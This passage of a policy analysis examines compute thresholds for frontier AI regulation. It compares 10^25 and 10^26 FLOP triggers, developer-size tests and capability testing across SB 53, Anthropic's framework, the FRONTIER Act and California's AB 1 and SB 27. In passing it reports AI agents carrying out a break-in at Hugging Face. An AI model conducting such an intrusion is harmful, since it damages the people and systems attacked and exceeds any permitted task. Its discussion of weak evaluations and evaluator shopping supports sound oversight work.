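Supporters of thresholds replied that Newsom had misunderstood their purpose. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (autumn 2024) argues that thresholds are for "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but that the next generation may have. Known harms, such as sexual deepfakes and racial bias, need other rules. Without a threshold, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model. The article predicts that this would lead to thousands of evaluations of models that were never likely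 to be dangerous, at a cost that would ruin many start-ups.

This was a good reply in 2024, but it relied on dangerous abilities appearing first in the models with the most compute. The article suggested a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to use. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, so a threshold chosen that way might have missed it. The article did recognize that reasoning models could cause this problem, and proposed also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold.

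The distinction between anticipated and known risks also leaves a gap. Once one company's model can carry out a network attack, that ability is a known risk, and the next model to have it may be much smaller. Computer-crime law lets the police pursue the attacker, but it doesn't require the smaller model's developer to test it first. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in even though SB 53's reporting duty did not apply, but only after the agents had broken in.

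Newsom's prediction about small models has held up better than his decision to veto SB 1047. Evo 2 and GLM-5.2 show that specialised or fairly small models can have useful biological or hacking skills, though not that either would make a serious attack much more likely. But vetoing the bill because it might miss small models left California without such a law for models of any size for a year. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in because it had several triggers. He may be right, but SB 1047 used the same 10^26 figure, so its coverage is less certain if the models involved were below that threshold.

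### Large models that pose little risk

Thresholds also cover models that prove fairly harmless. GPT-4 is above 10^25, and OpenAI's trial found that it gave at most mild uplift. One estimate puts GPT-4.5 at about 3 × 10^26, so it may be an example above 10^26. It scored lower than o3 on Anthropic's capability index, and OpenAI judged o3 below High. Most of the models that Epoch lists above 10^25 came out before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

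After his veto, Newsom had commissioned a group of experts to study the problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, found fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad, according to *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. In the firm's examples, a small model that helps design malware should receive scrutiny, while a large one that companies use only to analyse business data might not need it.

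The business-data example is not very convincing. A general-purpose model keeps its other abilities however its customers use it, and someone who stole the weights could use them for anything. GPT-4 is a better example, because OpenAI tested how much it helped people.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what the law requires. A company that can afford a 10^26 run can also afford to write a transparency report, and a European provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. The burden would be much heavier if crossing a threshold meant a delayed release or compulsory outside testing. A reassuring result for one model can also fail to hold for a later one. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index, so tests of GPT-4o would have revealed little about o3.

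### What a missed model would prove

Suppose Opus 5 was trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The American threshold would then have missed a model that its developer treats as dangerous. That could mean that the threshold is too high or that compute is a poor guide to danger. It could also mean that the threshold usually works well and this model is an exception.

Even a good filter makes mistakes fairly often. If a threshold misses 5% of dangerous models, the chance that it misses at least one out of ten is:

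1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or about 40%

If the threshold misses 5% of dangerous models, the chance that it misses three or more of the ten is about 1%. Three misses would therefore be strong evidence that the real rate is above 5%, though a single miss is only weak evidence against the threshold. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, which they may not be. If Anthropic trains unusually efficiently, several of its models could fall below the threshold for that reason, and they would be little evidence about other developers' models. Researchers would need the compute of dangerous models from several companies, all judged by the same standard, to estimate the real rate.

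They would also need to know which model had each capability first. If GPT-5.3-Codex is above 10^26, a regulator using that threshold would have had some warning of the hacking skills that GLM-5.2 showed four months later. The threshold would not have stopped people from downloading GLM-5.2.

A threshold is too high if compute ranks models in roughly the right order but the cut-off is above some of the dangerous ones. Imagine that all the dangerous models of 2026 used more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP and all the harmless ones used less. Lowering the threshold to 4 × 10^25 would then fix the problem, at least for that year. Unless developers also publish the compute of their harmless models, nobody can show that real models follow this pattern or tell how many more harmless models a lower threshold would cover. The new threshold would also go out of date as training methods became more efficient.

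If compute is a poor guide to danger, no threshold will separate dangerous models from harmless ones well. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is only weak evidence that compute is a poor guide, because OpenAI didn't judge o3 dangerous. Comparing pairs of models released at about the same time by different developers would give stronger evidence. Evaluators would test each pair without safeguards, with the same tools and the same inference budget, and ideally measure what people could do with each model. If the model with less training compute was often the more dangerous one, most of the models added by lowering the threshold would be harmless.

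Actual attempts at misuse could provide evidence that tests can't. Newsom's September order mentions several apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. If investigators published which models these people used and how much the models helped, and the developers disclosed the models' training compute, regulators could check the thresholds against these cases.

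## Choosing a threshold or another trigger

A lawmaker who suspects that the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses dangerous models could lower it or let it change over time. They could also use another trigger, such as the size of the developer or what the model can do in tests. Most current proposals combine these approaches.

### Lowering the threshold

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that Congress adopt a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the EU already uses. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers with models above that threshold to test for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and report serious incidents, but only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company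 showed lawmakers a draft bill in October, and a spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover Claude Opus 4 and any 2026 Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and the DNA model Evo 2 would still be below the threshold, and GLM-5.2 might be. So the change would mostly add models from large developers that already test what they release, and it would require those developers to keep testing.

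Developers could stay below 10^25 in the same ways they can stay below 10^26, by training a model on a stronger one's outputs or using more inference compute. Matching the best models would be harder below 10^25 than below 10^26, but better training methods make it easier each year.

David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, thinks 10^25 is too low. After the draft bill leaked, he wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes reports that in November he argued the rules would favour established developers, because large companies could bear the costs more easily than small ones.

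The size test in Anthropic's framework answers most of this objection. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, the chips for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, that cost will fall below $2 million by 2028, and many start-ups will be able to cross the compute threshold. But very few of them will meet the size test by earning $500 million from AI or spending $1 billion a year on research. If the draft bill includes the same test, it exempts the firms Sacks is worried about.

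Sacks's argument is stronger in the long term. The framework adjusts its revenue threshold only for inflation, so more software companies will exceed it as AI becomes a larger part of their business. Some of them may also count as developers because they modify someone else's large model.

The size test also creates a gap, because a small company with a dangerous model above 10^25 would have no duties under the framework.

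*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm that a product causes, than on a government approval system. Liability applies to models of any size, and the prospect of a lawsuit may make developers more careful. But few companies could pay the damages for an attack that killed thousands of people, so liability is weakest as a deterrent against the worst harms.

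The dispute is partly about regulation in general. Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. In *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"*, Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation, and that licensing does not always lead regulators to serve the companies they oversee.

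### How many models each threshold would cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They first projected the world's total AI computation, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest accounted for about 90% of the total.

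The table compares their forecasts with Epoch's list of known models. The forecasts are cumulative, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | Epoch's count, mid-2025 | Forecast for end of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch's count for 10^25 is consistent with the forecast, since half the year remained. For 10^26, at least one more model had to appear by December for the total to reach even the bottom of the forecast range. At about the same time, Epoch itself forecast only 10 models above 10^26 by 2026.

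McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is another reason to think the forecast of 24 may be too high. If large developers now put more of their computation into experiments, synthetic data and running models, they will do fewer very large training runs than the older pattern implies. Epoch's list stops in mid-2025, so it can't show which forecast was closer.

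Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence that the forecasts will hold. But they had set the method's main assumptions using data that included those years, so the check was not very demanding.

On the median forecasts, about 32 new models would pass 10^25 during 2026 and about 17 would pass 10^26. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore roughly double the number of new models a regulator had to deal with that year. The number of companies would probably grow less, because one company can release many models. Anthropic released at least eleven in 2026.

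The forecasts aren't direct estimates of how many models a law would cover. They include models that Chinese developers may never offer in the United States or Europe. They also leave out companies that modify an existing model, though some rules might cover them.

Researchers at MIRI have proposed much lower thresholds for a different purpose, which is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Their proposed international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. It would also require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They chose figures well below the compute used for the leading models because nobody knows how much superintelligence would take.

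A ban needs a wide safety margin because a single violation could be disastrous. A law that requires only testing and reports can accept more risk of missing a model, so MIRI's figures are not a recommendation for such a law. A reporting threshold of 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B, the largest version of Evo 2 and many other models. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data included 19 models above 10^24 and only 4 above 10^25. The true number above 10^24 was probably higher because the data includes only notable models. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 training run costs around $1 million, so a law with this threshold and no company size test would apply to many small companies.

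### Letting the threshold move

Any fixed threshold will become outdated, so a law can require regular review. Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review the criteria for which developers are covered at least once a year. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, keeps the 10^26 threshold but would have an official recommend each year, starting by January 2028, whether to update the main definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

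Reviewing the threshold works only if reviews keep up with improvements in training methods. If a review and the legislation that follows take 18 months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost fivefold in that time at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would fall more than thirtyfold. A regulator that can change the threshold can act faster than one that can only advise a legislature, but in either case the threshold should be low enough to allow for improvements before the next review.

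The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that grew out of the federal draft, would let a new Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold by rule, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary doesn't mention a power to lower it. Raising the threshold would spare developers of large models that turn out to be harmless, but dangerous models trained with less compute would still not be covered.

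A threshold can also move automatically. Kumar and Manning studied thresholds tied to the largest model trained so far. For example, a regulator could cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one. In general:

T = f × C

Here C is the compute of the largest run and f is a fixed fraction. If f is one-tenth, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models each year through 2028, with wide 90% intervals of about 6 to 35. The number does not keep growing as it does with a fixed threshold, which would be convenient for a regulator with a stable budget.

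The problem is that the threshold rises while the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose the largest run used 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and grows fourfold each year. Suppose also that a dangerous capability needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and that this requirement falls by a factor of 2.8 each year.

| Year | Largest run | Threshold at one-tenth | Compute needed for the capability | Would the moving threshold cover it? | Would a fixed 10^25 cover it? |
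|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |

The compute needed falls about elevenfold a year relative to the threshold (4 × 2.8). A developer using the best methods could produce the capability with less compute than the moving threshold after about three and a half months, compared with eight months for a fixed threshold of 10^26.

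A threshold tied to the largest training run makes more sense if the main danger comes from new capabilities. If the biggest spenders usually reach these first, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argue, a regulator watching them would have some warning. But help with a known biological weapon is just as dangerous after another company builds a bigger model. That danger falls if society gets better at defending itself, which may happen more slowly than the largest runs grow.

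Such a threshold would also rise for everyone when one company did an enormous training run, which could exempt its rivals and its own smaller models. To set the threshold, the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers usually keep secret.

A threshold could instead fall as training methods improve. One that started at 10^26 and halved every eight months would reach about 4 × 10^24 after three years. If the estimate of efficiency gains was right, it would keep covering the same capabilities, but it would also cover a growing number of small developers.

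### Regulating the developer

The amount spent on one model is less informative than it used to be, so a law could base its threshold on how much the company spends or earns. Companies already keep accounts of both, and auditors can check them. A developer also usually knows whether its spending or earnings exceed the limit before it trains a model.

California legislators added SB 53's revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Anyone who has begun training a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also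 have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their risks continuously.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, gives the sponsors' reasons for this design. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says that tying coverage to substantial research spending lets smaller innovators work on new technology instead of federal paperwork.

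The details of a test of developer size can matter as much as the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold of $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, a third of the annual threshold in Anthropic's framework. But the Act requires a developer to meet both a revenue test and a spending test, while Anthropic's framework requires only one of them. A laboratory with no revenue could therefore spend $5 billion a year and remain in the Act's lowest tier, though Anthropic's framework would cover it once it trained a model using more than 10^25 operations.

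All of these proposals keep the compute threshold. If OpenAI or Anthropic stayed below 10^26 operations in every training run, which Kaplan thinks may become possible, the FRONTIER Act would stop applying to its new models even though the company spends billions.

A law based only on the developer would cover every model from a company above the spending limit, including Claude Opus 5 and gpt-oss-120B, whatever compute they used. It would probably miss Evo 2, which came from a research institute and its partners, and any strong model from a small company. It would also cover trivial models from large companies, so it would need a short assessment for them.

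Companies could try to avoid a spending limit by moving research to affiliates or outside contractors, or by classifying it as something else. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together, which makes it harder to avoid the limit through them. Contractors are harder to cover, because a law that counted all of a company's suppliers would reach far beyond AI developers.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

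The most direct approach is to base developers' duties on what their models can do. If a model can carry out a network attack alone or substantially help a beginner make a weapon, its developer would need strong safeguards whatever the model cost to train. This rule could in principle cover every dangerous model that compute thresholds miss. Anthropic says in its framework that a capability threshold may make sense over time, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls. Microsoft has called for legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

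As MIRI points out, though, such tests have to wait for a trained model, which may cause harm before anyone releases it, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Testing at intervals during training would shorten the delay. A law could also require tests before a company uses a model internally, as California's bill AB 1 would.

A capability rule also needs a way to decide which models to test, since fully testing every model would be too burdensome. Government testers could pick models themselves, as AISI did with GLM-5.2. If they test an open-weight model after its release, they are too late to stop people downloading it, but they can still warn defenders.

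The result also depends on who runs the test. A developer that wants a low score could choose a test the model is likely to do badly on, give the model poor tools or make little effort to bring out its full capabilities. An outside evaluator has less reason to do this, unless it relies on the developer for future work.

Suppose a law imposes duties on any model that completes a simulated attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 38% chance of scoring below the cut-off by luck. If its developer can commission two independent tests and submit only the lowest score, the chance rises to 62%. With three tests, it is 76%. A law should therefore require developers to submit every result and treat models just below the cut-off as if they had crossed it.

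Anthropic's framework describes a related risk, "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluators. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund.

Anthropic's October draft was weaker. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs suggested that future proposals would address some of the problems. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license evaluators, and AB 1 would have the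 state assign them.

OpenAI made its own federal proposal in June, eight days before Anthropic did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal goes into far more detail about overriding state laws than about how to measure risks, define thresholds or set up the institutions that would assess models. This is a serious omission, because a capability trigger consists mostly of those measurements, thresholds and institutions. The developers' own capability thresholds are similarly vague.

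### A low compute threshold followed by tests

Heim and Koessler propose using compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to set the developer's duties. The compute threshold could be 10^25 operations. A developer planning a larger training run would notify the regulator, secure the weights, and then give the model a standard set of quick tests. If the results were clearly reassuring, the developer's duties would mostly end there. Otherwise, outside evaluators would run fuller tests with the safeguards off, and the developer would need stronger safeguards before using or releasing the model.

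This saves work, but a dangerous model escapes if either step fails. If 70% of dangerous models are above the compute threshold and the tests identify 90% of those, the law catches:

0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, or 63%

If a lower threshold covers 95% of dangerous models and the tests are equally good, the figure rises to about 86%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a compute threshold should be low when it decides which models get tested. On Kumar and Manning's forecasts, a threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26 would have added about 15 models to test in 2026, which seems manageable if most need only the quick tests.

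The regulator also needs a way to regulate models below the threshold. The European Commission can already do this by designating individual models. Specialised biological models such as Evo 2 probably need a separate rule that accounts for their training data.

Anthropic's framework is close to this design, with a threshold of 10^25 and required testing, but it exempts small developers. A lawmaker could keep most of the benefit of that exemption by requiring small developers above 10^25 to do only the quick tests. Sacks would probably still object to the cost, but a company that has just spent millions of dollars on training should be able to afford a fixed set of automated tests.

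### The pending bills

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked for SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These changes would make duties begin earlier but would not alter the 10^26 threshold.

California lawmakers introduced two bills on 7 December 2026 that use a lower compute threshold. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53 to lower its threshold to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is mainly about slowing AI development. Its limits would apply to developers that have trained a model above 10^25 and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year.

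| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | 10^25 | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly research spending |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | 10^26 | No minimum for basic duties; two higher tiers by revenue and spending |
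| AB 1 | Introduced in California | 10^25 | State-assigned evaluators for large frontier developers |
| SB 27 | Introduced in California | 10^25 | Over $1 billion in yearly frontier research spending |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor both California bills. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bills.

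Even SB 27's supporters see a problem with its scope. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised Secure AI Project on the bill, warn in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that companies could do their AI research with models below 10^25, which the bill's limits don't cover. They think training methods are improving fast enough that a new model below 10^25 could outperform the older, larger models that the bill would still let companies use for research. The $1 billion test also counts only spending on models above 10^25, so a company might escape the limits altogether by shifting its work to smaller ones. *Analyzing SB 27* recommends removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

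That criticism is more serious for SB 27 than for AB 1. A company would give up a lot of capability by keeping its commercial models below 10^25 just to avoid AB 1's tests and reports. It has a much stronger reason to look for a way around SB 27, which restricts how much research it can do.

Federal law could override the California bills. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the existing California, New York and Illinois laws most. The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from setting their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. If Congress passed either bill as written, 10^26 could become the only American threshold for those duties, even if California had already chosen 10^25.

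Companies would have one set of rules to follow, which is the sponsors' main argument. But any mistake in the federal threshold would apply nationwide, and no stricter state law would cover the models it missed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the federal draft the best frontier safety framework yet proposed but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrides so much state law. A lower federal threshold, or one that an official could lower, would weaken his objection.

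### Questions to ask about any trigger

- Would it have covered Claude Opus 4, GLM-5.2 and Evo 2, and if not, does another rule cover them?
- How many models and companies would it cover this year and in three years?
- Can the developer tell before training whether the law will apply?
- Can someone outside the company check the answer?
- What is the cheapest way to avoid it, and would avoiding it also make the model less dangerous?
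- Who can change it, how quickly, and in both directions?
- If it depends on tests, who chooses and pays the testers, and must the developer submit every result?
- Does it apply before the company uses the model internally?
- Are the duties light enough for the harmless models it will cover by mistake?
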